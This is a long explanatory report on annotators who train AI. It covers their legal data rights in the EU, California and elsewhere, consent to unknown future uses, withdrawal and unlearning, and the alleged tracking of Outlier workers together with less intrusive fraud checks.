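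The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which is data about someone's body or behavior, such as their face, voice or gait. The Commission's guidelines treat typing rhythm as biometric, but not the content of a written text. Software that claimed to detect an annotator's frustration from her webcam or typing rhythm would therefore be illegal. The ban wouldn't apply if the software used the words in her comments instead, but a platform that monitored her this way would violate Article 7 of the directive, which isn't limited to biometric data and has no medical or safety exception.

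Neither the questionnaire nor a simple count of 212 keystrokes is emotion recognition. The AI Act does protect people the directive leaves out, such as office employees who label data for their employer.

### California's narrower protections

The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to workers' data since January 2023. It protects employees, job applicants and independent contractors who live in California, if the company collecting their data exceeds certain thresholds for revenue or data. They can find out what data the company collects about them, get a copy of it, correct it, ask for its deletion and stop the company from selling it. The company may not retaliate against them for using these rights.

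The definition of personal information covers much of the metadata collected about annotators. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2027* (2026), it includes employment information, online activity, and inferences used to profile someone's psychological trends, attitudes, intelligence or abilities. It covers a personality score whether the score comes from the annotator's own answers or is inferred by an algorithm. It excludes de-identified information.

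The main difference between California's law and the GDPR is that a company in California doesn't need a lawful basis from a fixed list. Collection must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to a purpose, but it doesn't usually require permission. Ethnicity and religious beliefs count as sensitive, which lets people limit some uses of them. California doesn't classify political opinions as sensitive, although the EU gives them special protection.

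Two bills in 2026 would have gone further. One, AB 2027, would have barred employers from using a worker's personal information to train AI "to replicate, automate, or replace a worker's job," or from giving it to others for that purpose. It covered independent contractors and allowed penalties of up to $500 per worker for each violation. An earlier draft, shown in the marked-up text on GovBuddy's *AB 2027* (2026), would also have limited all collection of worker data to what was strictly necessary to administer the job.

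The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, argued that it was essential to stop employers from making workers train their own replacements. The California Chamber of Commerce called the restrictions sweeping and unworkable, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Fienberg (2026), writing for a market-research trade group in *California Bill Defeated Would Have Prohibited Synthetic Data and AI Training*, argued that people paid to take part in research might count as contractors, in which case companies couldn't have used their answers to build simulated respondents.

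Annotation would have been a still harder case under AB 2027, because annotators are paid to train AI. If a platform had paid marketers to write model answers for a client that wanted to automate marketing, the arrangement could have been illegal even if the marketers were well paid and fully informed. This would have depended largely on whether their answers still counted as personal information after the platform removed their identities. The bill never became law. It passed two committees, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it on May 14, 2026 (LegiScan, *CA AB2027*, 2026).

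The governor signed a much reduced version of AB 1883 on September 30, 2026, and under California's usual timetable it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), prohibits employers from using AI-based surveillance tools to recognize, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data. Neural data come from measuring activity in the nervous system. Chen, writing for the labor-law blog OnLabor, points out that guesses based on keystroke pace or heart rate don't count as neural data. But a guess about someone's mood from her typing could still fall under the ban on inferring emotions.

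The ban on inferring emotions applies to more than biometric data, so in that respect it is broader than the AI Act's. It could cover software that detects anger in an annotator's written comments. But the law doesn't prevent employers from using surveillance tools to ensure safety, and it exempts some work on aircraft, defense and national security. The penalty is at most $500 per violation.

The law's greatest weakness for annotators is that it protects "employees" and no longer names independent contractors, as an earlier version did, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Most crowdwork platforms treat their annotators as contractors, so those annotators may first have to prove that they are legally employees. Senate amendments also removed workers' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, leaving enforcement mainly to the state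 Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The signed law also lacks a ban, included in earlier versions, on employers using surveillance tools to infer workers' religious beliefs or disabilities.

### Kenya, India and the Philippines

Annotators outside Europe and California often have data rights under local law. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 resembles the GDPR, with a national commissioner, rights of access and objection, and extra protection for sensitive data. Sensitive data includes ethnic origin, belief, biometrics, marital status and the names of family members. The act can apply to foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya.

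India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, but the government issued the detailed rules only in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to meet most duties. The act has no separate category for sensitive data, so it treats caste or religion like any other personal data. It also allows employers to process data for employment purposes without consent.

The Philippines' Data Privacy Act of 2012 protects some fields more strictly than the GDPR does. It classes age, marital status and education as sensitive, along with ethnicity, health, and religious and political affiliations. A developer that uses one questionnaire in every country may therefore face stricter rules for some answers in the Philippines than in Italy.

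Enforcing these rights against a foreign developer is difficult, and the local outsourcing firm is usually an easier target.

### Five fields and their rules

The table covers annotators who work through a platform in the EU or live in California. The third column applies fully only where national law has put the directive into effect.

| Field | GDPR | Other EU rules | California |
|---|---|---|---|
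| Age | Ordinary personal data; needs a lawful basis and no more precision than the purpose requires | No specific ban | Personal information under the Consumer Privacy Act |
| Ethnicity | Special-category data; usually needs explicit consent or a research exception | Article 7 bars automated management systems from inferring it | Sensitive personal information; the worker can limit some uses |
| Personality score | Ordinary personal data, unless it reveals beliefs, politics or health | Article 7 may bar its use in managing workers if it describes a "psychological state" | Personal information, even when inferred |
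| Keystrokes | Ordinary personal data; usually rest on legitimate interests | Article 7 bars collection outside work; Article 9 requires notice; the AI Act bans inferring emotions from typing rhythm | Personal information; AB 1883 bars using AI to infer an employee's emotions from them |
| Face scan | Special-category data when used to confirm identity | Article 7 allows a check against the worker's own photo but not a database search; the AI Act bans reading emotions from it | Sensitive when used to identify someone; AB 1883 bars using AI to infer an employee's emotions from it |

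## Can annotators consent to uses that are not yet known?

A company may use an annotator's ratings for years, in models nobody had planned when she took the job. The company often has a lawful basis other than her consent, but research ethics usually requires asking her. She can meaningfully consent to a described class of future uses if the class has limits and someone enforces them. If she consents to "any purpose", she knows almost nothing about how her ratings will be used, and she can rarely take them back once a developer has published them or trained a model on them.

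### What valid consent requires

The Belmont Report, which has guided US research ethics since the late 1970s, requires that people receive enough information, understand it and choose voluntarily. Research rules and the GDPR also require that people be able to withdraw their consent. Annotation makes all of these conditions hard to meet.

Annotators lack information partly because companies withhold it and partly because future uses are unknown. A platform that won't name its client could still describe it as a chatbot company or a defense contractor, but nobody can describe a model that doesn't exist yet. *Automated Classification of Tutors' Dialogue Acts Using Generative AI* (2025) cites an argument by Stahl and Eke that people must understand the purpose and risks of data use rather than agree to vague terms. It advises researchers who use AI tools on people's data to explain all the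 possible uses beforehand. Researchers can't do that for a dataset that strangers will download.

A signature is also poor evidence of understanding. In a randomized trial that Amy McGuire and colleagues published in 2011, 323 people joining genome studies in Houston received one of three consent forms. At first, 84 percent chose to release their data publicly. The researchers then discussed all the options with them in detail and let them choose again. This time 53 percent chose public release, 33 percent chose a database with controlled access, and 14 percent refused to share. Annotators who click through a page of terms rarely get such a discussion.

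People may know that their work trains AI without having agreed to that use. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes interviews with "reluctant data contributors," who would withdraw their data from AI training if they could. One of them, Sabrina, did volunteer data work for an online community and knew that her work was training AI. She could not refuse that use without giving up the work altogether.

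### Are annotators research subjects?

At US universities, an institutional review board (IRB) checks how researchers obtain consent, but only if the people involved count as human subjects. The federal Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person *about whom* a researcher obtains information. The researcher must either interact with the person and use the resulting information, or handle private information that identifies the person.

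Language researchers have seldom raised the question. *Beyond Fair Pay*, by Boaz Shmueli and his coauthors, found 703 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2020 that used crowdworkers, and only 14 mentioned ethics review or an exemption from it. The paper points out that researchers can't exempt their own studies. If a study involves human subjects, an ethics board has to confirm the exemption, however harmless the study is.

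Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) argued in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that many of these workers aren't human subjects, because the information comes from them but isn't about them. In one experiment they discuss, researchers paid two groups 15 cents for each question they wrote and offered one group another 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. Those workers were subjects, because the researchers compared the two groups' behavior. Someone who marks nouns and verbs in a text is not a subject, because the researchers learn about language, not about her.

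Their main argument is that a labeling task should fall into the same category whoever does it. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves. A crowdworker who does the same task should therefore count as an extra member of the research team rather than a research subject. Otherwise, every laboratory assistant who gives a colleague useful information would be a research subject too.

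*Beyond Fair Pay*, by Shmueli and colleagues, claims that crowdworkers' status as human subjects can be a gray area. For example, a worker who labels hate speech may reveal her politics, and researchers using Amazon Mechanical Turk automatically receive a record of how long she took. Kaushik and colleagues describe the paper as suggesting that all crowdwork is human-subjects research, which is a stronger claim than it makes. The paper also raises the concern that requiring review for all crowdwork would put universities at a disadvantage against companies.

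The symmetry argument works well for NVIDIA's preference dataset, because annotators checked facts and the team averaged their scores, so a researcher could have done the same job. It works badly for Community Alignment, whose annotators were subjects by Kaushik's own test. They gave their own opinions, a researcher at Meta can't supply the opinion of a 60-year-old Brazilian, and the differences between annotators were part of what the team was studying.

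Kaushik and colleagues also identified a loophole. One team can collect data from workers and publish it with anonymous codes, without analyzing the workers. Another team can then use that data to study the workers without contacting them or learning their names. The two studies may both avoid review, although a single study that did both would need it. They cite a team that trained models on published question-answering datasets to predict which crowdworker had written a given text.

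Kaushik's team proposed adding the word "releases" to the federal definition, so that the team that collected the data would need approval before publishing any that could answer questions about the workers. A team could still avoid review by splitting its project into two studies and not publishing the data between them, so they also asked boards to consider related studies together. But a board can do that only if researchers already know what they will study later, and Kaushik's team acknowledges that in machine learning these questions often arise after the data has been collected.

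Research groups still treat similar work differently. For *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), annotators labeled videos of young children under a Stanford protocol that covered their recruitment, training and supervision. For *PRISM* (2026), which studies language models' internal activity and is unrelated to the PRISM preference dataset, members of a related lab did the labeling in paid work time. No ethics board separately reviewed that study, but the researchers told the lab members that their labels would calibrate a scoring guide and an automated judge for the project. Many crowdworkers don't learn the specific purpose of their labels.

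### Specific, broad, tiered and dynamic consent

Medical researchers faced the problem of unknown future uses earlier, when they began storing blood and tissue in biobanks, and they developed several kinds of consent in response.

**Specific consent** covers one described study. It gives people the most control, but researchers must find everyone again and ask permission for each new use. Institutions that ignore what people understood a study to be for may have to compensate them. In the early 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai tribe, who understood that it was for research on diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The consent forms had referred more generally to behavioral and medical disorders, but in 2010 the university settled the dispute by paying 41 tribe members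 $700,000 and returning the samples.

**Broad consent** is agreement to a class of future uses that are not yet specified. About 500,000 people gave UK Biobank broad consent for health research, and it has supported thousands of studies that nobody could have listed when they joined. Participants depend on the biobank to enforce the limits. In 2023 *The Observer* reported that UK Biobank had shared data with companies in the insurance business, despite an earlier pledge that insurers would not get it. UK Biobank replied that the data contained no names and that the companies had used it for permitted health research.

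Consent to future uses varies widely in scope. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) reports that some terms for reusing brain data prohibit re-identification or malicious use, while others allow any future research on health and disease, and sometimes commercial use. Annotators' consent is often broader still. Unlike a biobank, an openly licensed preference dataset usually has no defined field of research, no committee that reviews applications and no way to contact participants.

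**Tiered consent** lets people accept some uses and refuse others. The Houston trial supports this approach, because a third of the participants ended up choosing controlled access, which a yes-or-no form doesn't offer. **Dynamic consent** also lets people change their choices over time, usually through an online account. The CHRIS health study in South Tyrol, Italy, has used it since 2011 with more than 13,000 participants.

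Dynamic consent seems to suit unknown uses best, but it requires the platform to stay in contact with annotators and keep the key that links their names to their codes, even though destroying that key is one of the better ways to protect them. Many crowdworkers also change platforms or email addresses, and anyone who gets a request every month may start approving requests without reading them. Tiered consent with one further question before publication is a reasonable compromise, because the platform has to keep the key for months instead of decades.

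### What annotators agreed to in 2026

*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) came close to that compromise. The team recruited 601 people through Prolific to play decision-making games and obtained their informed consent at the start. Before publishing the data, the team let participants opt out of the release, and 10 did. The public dataset omits their records, but the experiments used data from all 601 people, so the opt-out covered publication but not the training of the team's model. The other 591 did not necessarily approve of publication, because anyone who ignored the question counted as agreeing.

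Most projects ask annotators for consent only once. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 annotators compared how AI agents handled private information and consented to the use of their "judgments and rationales." The paper's ethics statement mentions no limits on that use, and the dataset's Apache 2.0 license lets anyone reuse the data, including commercially. The annotators gave no directly identifying information, which reduces the risk to their privacy but gives them no say over what people build with their rationales.

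*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) recruited computer scientists on the freelance website Upwork. By accepting the job offer, participants also accepted an attached agreement that the Allen Institute for AI uses for all its annotation projects there. The offer described the specific task and data involved, but the agreement has to be general enough to fit every project, and nobody could take the job while rejecting one of the agreement's terms.

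Some forms set clearer limits. Participants in *RealityTest* (2026), a UK government study of whether chatbots disclose that they are AI, learned that only a small number of researchers would see the raw data, and that the team would publish only aggregated results and keep research data for three years after publication. Such limits matter only if later users follow them. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* combined several video collections and kept each one's original terms. For videos already on YouTube, it published only its own annotations. Smith and colleagues advise developers to check new uses against the original conditions of access, and not to use material derived from research data outside research.

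### Consent from people who need the money

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues that a choice isn't voluntary if someone makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. On that view, an annotator who accepts intrusive terms because she can't otherwise pay the rent hasn't freely consented, even if nobody threatened her. US research rules reflect a similar concern. *Beyond Fair Pay* notes that they list economically disadvantaged people among the groups that need additional safeguards.

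The usual reply is that overriding a poor annotator's decision to accept work is paternalistic. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer distinguished threats, which leave people worse off if they refuse, from offers, which add an option. A platform that offers an annotator work hasn't caused her poverty. If a regulator forbids her to accept, she is still poor and loses the income.

This reply is strong when the choice is between the job and no job, but much weaker when a company attaches extra uses to the job. Suppose a platform needs someone's ratings to improve a chatbot and also wants to publish them with her political views. It could pay her for the ratings and let her refuse publication. Requiring the platform to offer that choice isn't paternalistic, because it gives her more options. A project like *PrivacyAlign* is an exception, because its purpose included creating a public dataset. The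 team could reasonably make publication a condition of taking part, if people know before they start.

Platforms can also pay people for the time they spend reading terms, so that those who refuse lose less. Balepur's team took a similar approach with applicants, asking them to log paid hours for the initial form and interview whether or not it later gave them more work.

Some uses may still be worth banning outright, because one person's agreement can put pressure on others. If most annotators let a platform build models that imitate them, the platform may stop hiring those who refuse. Minimum-wage laws address a similar problem by not letting anyone agree to work for less. A ban on a use restricts individuals, and its supporters have to show that it protects annotators as a group more than it harms them through lost work.

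### Objections to what the work is for

An annotator may be happy with her pay and privacy but object to the project's purpose. Katya, the former marketer who wrote model answers for an unnamed Mercor client, was helping to automate work like her own. Asking for her consent would let her refuse work she opposes. It wouldn't protect other marketers, who never had a choice, and the client could probably hire someone else. The effect on a profession is therefore a matter for unions and legislatures, as in California's failed AB 2027. But the platform can still tell her that the client wants to automate marketing.

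Military work raises a similar objection, with more at stake for some people. In 2019 *The Intercept* reported that Google had used the crowdwork platform Figure Eight to get images labeled for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. The workers reportedly did not know what the labels were for. A client can usually disclose that a project is military, even though it may have good reasons to keep the details secret.

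That disclosure doesn't help with general-purpose models. An annotator may rate a chatbot's explanations of chemistry for a civilian company that later sells the model to an army. The company could promise never to make such a sale, but few developers will limit their future business for the sake of annotators. If the company won't promise this, the honest course is to warn annotators that such a sale could happen.

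Simulating an annotator is different because it mainly affects her. Asano and colleagues trained a model on some participants' games, then tested whether it could predict a new person's choices in one game from her choices in another. Judging by its scores in games about risk and delayed rewards, the model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 45 percent. That probability fell to 42 percent when the researchers gave the model someone else's earlier choices and to 41 percent when they gave it none.

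The improvement is small, and the games were not annotation tasks. But it came from a single earlier game, and an annotator may leave thousands of ratings. A good imitation could keep producing judgments like hers after the platform stops paying her. Individual consent suits this use well, because she bears most of the harm and the developer can easily exclude her data.

### What withdrawal can achieve

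Withdrawal is simple before a developer publishes data or trains on it, provided the developer can find the annotator's record. In *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (Shen, Ying and colleagues, 2026), annotators consented by continuing past an information page, which explained that they could withdraw at any time without penalty. The team collected no names, emails or IP addresses. This protects annotators' privacy, but someone who changes her mind a week later may be unable to show which ratings are hers. A developer can avoid this conflict by giving each annotator a random receipt code to send back if she wants her ratings deleted.

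After publication, the developer can remove an annotator's data from later versions of the dataset and ask people who have copies to do the same. UK Biobank does this with some success because it approves every user and can send them lists of participants who have left, but the publisher of an open dataset doesn't know who has copies. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier uses of the data, such as completed studies, unlawful.

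Removing someone's influence from a trained model is the hardest case. The only certain way is to retrain the model without that person's data. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published a method that requires less computation. The developer divides the data among several smaller models and combines their predictions. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the models trained on that person's data.

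How it divides the data matters a great deal. Suppose there are 20 smaller models and an annotator made 65 comparisons, about the average in Community Alignment. If the developer scatters her comparisons at random, the expected number of models it has to retrain is

20 × (1 − (19/20)^65) ≈ 19

If the developer keeps each person's comparisons together, it has to retrain only one model. This could be practical for a small reward model but is much less so for a large chatbot. If a chatbot has already learned from the reward model's scores, the developer has to repeat that training too.

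Other methods of machine unlearning adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. They take less computing but are less reliable. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that, after unlearning by methods designed to keep the models useful, language models retained about 21 percent of the material they were supposed to forget. When the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, the figure rose to 83 percent. Those tests measured the removal of text. The removal of an annotator's preferences is harder to check, because the model may behave the same way as a result of other people's ratings.

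Fully removing an annotator's data would often change a model very little. Sixty-five comparisons are about 0.03 percent of Community Alignment, so retraining a chatbot without them would be expensive and make almost no visible difference. An annotator probably has more reason to care about any part of the model that represents her individually, and the developer can delete that part without retraining the rest.

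Regulators sometimes make a company delete models it developed with data it should never have used. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required this of the photo-storage company Everalbum, which had developed face-recognition models with users' photos. The order was a penalty for deceiving users, and it does not help an annotator who consented properly and later changed her mind.

### A form with five choices

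Suppose the Dublin platform invites the veterinarian from Molise to spend two weeks rating a chatbot's advice to pet owners. The form names the Californian developer and explains that the chatbot will answer some questions that owners now pay vets to answer. Her pay doesn't depend on whether she agrees to the optional uses, and an empty box counts as a refusal.

| Use | What the form tells her | Her choice | What she can undo later |
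|---|---|---|---|
| Train and test the pet-care chatbot | This is the job, so refusing means not taking it | Yes | She can stop at any time and keep her pay for finished work; the developer deletes her ratings if she asks before training starts on June 1 |
| Train the developer's later models | Their purposes are unknown; the developer will delete the ratings after five years | Yes | She can keep her ratings out of future training, but not remove them from finished models |
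| Train systems that a military or police client commissions | Refusing doesn't stop such clients from buying the developer's general models | No | – |
| Publish her ratings with her country and age band, but without her written reasons | Anyone can copy and reuse them, and nobody can recall the copies | Not yet | The platform will ask again before publication, and after that she can leave only later versions |
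| Build a model that predicts her own answers | It could do similar work in her place, without paying her | No | – |

An annotator's choices may conflict if she lets a developer train general models on her ratings but not military ones. If the developer trains a general model on her ratings in 2028 and then sells it to an army, it has kept its promise, although she may feel that it hasn't. To rule that out, she has to refuse the general use as well. The consent form should explain this before she chooses.

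The developer also has to store these choices with every rating and filter the data before each new use. The people who refuse may differ from those who agree. If Albanian-speaking vets are more worried about recognition and decline publication, their views will be missing from the public dataset, much as they would be if the developer had deleted rare profiles. The developer can report how many people refused in each group that is large enough not to expose anyone.

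The platform can also test whether the optional choices are really optional. Six months after annotators make them, it can compare how much work it has offered to those who refused and to similar annotators who agreed. If those who refused are getting fewer invitations, refusing is costing them income, and the platform needs to hide these choices from the people and software that assign work.

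## What do platforms record while annotators work, and is it lawful?

Platforms record annotators to check their identity and to manage and pay for their work. Some companies also train AI on the recordings. One screenshot can serve all these purposes, but European law requires a justification for each. Identity checks and time records are often lawful if the platform keeps them narrow. Advertising trackers on the pages where people work are much harder to justify, and so are repeated face scans when the platform's only justification is its own interests. Regulators in four countries have received complaints about both practices at Outlier, which Scale AI owns.

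### The investigation of Outlier

On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints over Scale AI's alleged tracking of Outlier workers, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Each concerns a single worker. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that no single regulator takes the lead because Scale AI has no main establishment in the EU. The four authorities could reach different conclusions. Noyb says in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* that the platform has more than 900,000 freelancers, but nobody has established how many the alleged tracking affected.

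The complaints build on *Surveillance at scale*, a report published on October 15 by two research groups, DiPLab, which studies the working conditions of people who train AI, and Reversing.Works, which does technical investigations that support unions. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) reports that the groups interviewed 35 people and identified 16 tools that Outlier used to monitor its workers. Reuters put the number of trackers in the complaints at up to 19.

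The researchers had planned legal action from early on. *AI Workers' rights litigation*, by Le Bonniec and Casilli, describes a project that would begin with interviews and more than 50 internal training documents, continue with a technical analysis, and end in litigation across the EU. The team therefore had a reason to look for violations, and the interviewees were not a random sample. But other people with Outlier accounts can repeat much of the technical work.

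When a browser opens a web page, it also contacts any outside companies whose code the page contains, and a network capture logs those contacts. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) describes a capture from May 22, 2026, included in the Dutch complaint. While the worker used Outlier, the browser connected to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google, Fullstory, Segment and several other services. Some of these have ordinary uses, such as measuring which pages people visit, so the number of trackers is a poor guide to how intrusive they are.

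Fullstory offers a more revealing service called session replay. Its code copies the structure of a page, then logs and timestamps every page change, cursor movement and text box entry. The software can later redraw the page and play these events back in order. According to the French complaint, Fullstory logged cursor activity and keyboard input on Outlier and sent data every few seconds. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that DiPLab found the resulting file could be turned into a video of an entire work session.

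A replay can contain more than the annotator submits. Suppose the invented veterinarian from Molise writes that she stopped praying after her mother died, then deletes the sentence and submits only "Kinder" as her reason. The reason in the dataset is harmless, but the replay may still contain the deleted sentence unless the platform has set the software to mask what people type.

Advertising trackers collect less from the page but can reveal to companies outside the AI industry who is working on it. The complaints allege that trackers associated with TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook received IP addresses, identifiers and page details. If an annotator is logged in to LinkedIn in the same browser, LinkedIn may be able to match her visit to a profile with her name and employer. Meta, which owns Facebook, is a Scale AI customer and holds 49 percent of the company.

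Carrer reports that some of the tools also sent data to AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. This alone doesn't establish that the developers learned anything about the workers, because an annotation page may need to contact a developer's model to get the answers that people rate.

### The legal claims and Scale AI's reply

noyb argues that Outlier ran trackers without valid consent. EU rules on electronic privacy require consent before a website stores or reads information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service that person requested. A cookie that keeps an annotator logged in falls under that exception, but an advertising tracker almost certainly doesn't. Session replay would also be hard to justify as strictly necessary, since people can rank answers without it.

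Scale AI told Reuters on October 28 that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate," and that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) does disclose some of these practices. It mentions cookies and pixel tags, and says the company shares personal information with social-media and advertising networks to market itself there. Its examples of automatically collected data include IP addresses and device types but not keystrokes or cursor movements, although it refers readers to a separate cookie policy. Disclosing a practice does not establish that workers consented to it. To settle that question, regulators can check which trackers the site loaded before a worker had agreed to anything, and whether she could refuse them and keep working.

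**Face and document checks.** Outlier's workers must send identity documents and video of their faces to Persona, a verification company. According to the complaints, these checks are invasive and Outlier repeated them without explanation. Under the 2025 policy, Scale AI may require a check at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter," and may keep measurements of a worker's face for up to two years after she last uses the service.

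Scale AI's policy bases these checks on the company's legitimate interest in reducing fraud. That basis is weak because biometrics used to identify someone are special-category data, for which legitimate interests are not enough. The company may also ask for explicit consent on the screen where the scan begins. That consent would be more convincing if every worker could choose another method, but the policy offers an alternative only "under certain circumstances."

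**Access requests.** Four workers asked Scale AI for their data and received no answer, according to noyb. The GDPR normally gives companies a month to respond. This should be the easiest claim to decide, because it depends on whether Scale AI replied. A company may ask for proof of identity first, but one that already has someone's passport scan and face measurements will struggle to argue that it can't identify them. Scale AI's answers could also help settle the dispute over trackers.

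noyb wants the regulators to consider fines and to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. Carrer describes an automated system that distributes work on the basis of people's performance and behavior, which makes the tracking relevant to what they earn. No regulator had ruled when Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, reviewed the case on November 3.

### Screenshots and time trackers

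Outlier also has a screen-monitoring tool, which Scale AI described in a notice dated August 19, 2026. On projects that use it, the tool captures the annotator's screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. The images can include other browser tabs, notifications and information about other people. Scale AI deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and keeps video for up to 90 days, with some exceptions. The company says the tool can't use the webcam or microphone, or record keystrokes that don't appear on the screen.

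Someone working 40 hours a week on such projects would produce about 2,400 images in that time. Software examines the images, and a detection can lead to a suspended account or withheld pay. In severe cases, a single image may be enough to trigger these penalties.

Scale AI told Reuters that workers turn on the monitoring tool themselves, and that it prevents fraud, protects clients' secrets and makes payments accurate. But Popular AI found that the notice expressly relies on legitimate interests under the GDPR, not consent, and treats the browser's screen-sharing request as technical permission only. An annotator who refuses can stay on Outlier and do other projects, but can't do paid sessions on the monitored ones. Scale AI's legal position is more cautious than its public reply, and probably sounder, because consent is doubtful when refusing means losing paid work.

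To rely on legitimate interests, Scale AI would still have to show that no less intrusive method would work. In December 2024 the French data-protection authority fined a real-estate company €40,000 over software that counted pauses in keyboard and mouse use as idle time and took regular screenshots. The company also filmed its employees continuously, so the case is not an exact precedent. Scale AI can argue that it monitors only some projects and that annotators start the tool themselves. But a screenshot every minute is frequent and can easily capture a private message. The Platform Work Directive forbids monitoring systems to process private conversations, so the screenshots are legally risky wherever the directive is in force.

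Other platforms use similar software. Mercor, which required the former marketer Katya to run monitoring software on her computer, has used a commercial time tracker called Insightful. Insightful can record which applications and websites are open, measure active and idle time, and take screenshots. How much it collects depends on the settings the customer chooses.

The freelance website Upwork takes about six screenshots an hour on contracts that use its time-tracking app. The app counts keystrokes but doesn't record which keys were pressed. Freelancers can delete a screenshot if they give up the pay for those ten minutes. Clients can still see a good deal, but Upwork verifies hours with about a tenth as many screenshots as Outlier's tool.

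### Rented accounts and borrowed answers

Platforms have a fraud problem. Outlier pays different rates in different countries, so a European or American account is worth money to someone in a country with lower pay. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a market for these accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. Some people sell accounts outright, and some account owners rent theirs to a "tasker," who does the work for a share of the pay.

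An AlgorithmWatch reporter posed as a Spanish resident and contacted "Felix," who had a Kenyan phone number. Felix began opening an Outlier account in the reporter's name using a residential proxy, which routes internet traffic through a household connection and is harder to detect than an ordinary VPN. Outlier texted the Spanish phone and asked for a photo ID, and the reporter stopped there. Felix said he got ten false accounts ready for work each day.

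The reporter also tried to buy an account. The seller took $70, then another $30, and demanded $50 more without handing over the account. In another test, AlgorithmWatch advertised for taskers and offered them 40 percent of an account's earnings. Six Kenyans discussed the offer. One said a Canadian account owner already gave him 50 percent, and another said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

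These claims come from people selling an illicit service, at least one of whom was cheating his customers, and they can't be used to estimate what share of Outlier's accounts are used by someone other than the owner. But they do show why a single document check is inadequate, since the real resident can pass it and then give someone else the password. A later face scan makes renting less convenient because the owner has to be available, but an owner who expects half the pay may be willing to do one occasionally.

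Location fraud can also spoil the data. A developer that wants Spanish people's opinions may get a Kenyan's opinions recorded under a Spanish annotator's code, age and region, which would make the dataset seem more representative than it is. For a mathematics problem, the annotator's location matters much less than whether the answer is right.

Platforms also worry that annotators submit a chatbot's work as their own. A developer that unknowingly trains its model on another model's output may reproduce that model's errors. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers on a Mechanical Turk summarizing task had used a language model. The sample was small, but the team recorded keystrokes, which helped them tell typed text from pasted text.

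A later study by Veselovsky and colleagues found a less intrusive way to reduce workers' use of language models. About 30 percent of workers used one when they had no instructions about it. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by roughly half. Chatbots are far better now, so workers may be more tempted to use them.

No monitoring software can catch every annotator who uses a chatbot. Someone comparing two answers can ask a chatbot on her phone which is better, then click that one. No pasted text or chatbot window appears on her computer, and the chatbot will probably pass an attention test.

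### Checks that need less data

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it combines identity checks with "real-time behavioral signals" and fraud detection, and investigates suspicious accounts. Platforms have good reasons for checks like these, but most of their aims do not require recording everything on an annotator's screen.

| Aim | More intrusive method | Method that needs less data | What the second method misses |
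|---|---|---|---|
| Stop people renting out accounts | Face scans at regular intervals | A login key tied to one device, with a face check when the device changes | Owners who give the tasker remote access to the device |
| Confirm the country | Continuous location tracking | A document check that stores only the result, plus a local payment account | Residents who cooperate with a tasker |
| Catch pasted AI answers | Full keystroke log or screen video | A record that someone pasted a long passage into the answer box | Text copied by hand from another device |
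| Pay for time worked | A screenshot every minute | The times when someone opened and submitted each task | Idle time while a task is open |
| Advertise the platform | Trackers on work pages | Trackers only on recruitment pages, with consent | Nothing needed for the work |

Some projects may justify more monitoring. A client with unreleased products has a stronger case for monitoring screens than one that wants ratings of pet-care advice. The platform could still capture only the task window, so that it doesn't record a message from the annotator's doctor.

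Checks can also fail honest people, and repetition makes that more likely. Suppose a face scan wrongly rejects one honest worker in 1,000. The chance of at least one wrongful rejection in n independent checks is

1 − 0.999^n

That comes to about 5 percent over 50 weekly checks and 22 percent over 250 daily ones. The risk is higher for people the software recognizes less reliably, since the same person tends to fail again. A platform that checks often therefore needs a quick way for a person to correct mistakes, especially if a failed scan blocks payment.

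Paying the same rate everywhere could reduce fraud without monitoring. If Outlier did this for mathematics tasks, a tasker in Nairobi would have little reason to rent an Italian account to do them. Equal rates would cost the platform more or lower some people's pay, and they wouldn't help people in countries where Outlier offers no work.

### When the recording is the training data

AI agents that operate a computer need examples of how people do it. A useful recording pairs an image of the screen with the person's next action, such as a click at a certain position or a typed word. The developer trains the model to predict the action from the image and the goal. A keystroke count doesn't show what the person did, so a recording made for training has to include content that a platform could leave out if it only wanted to check hours.

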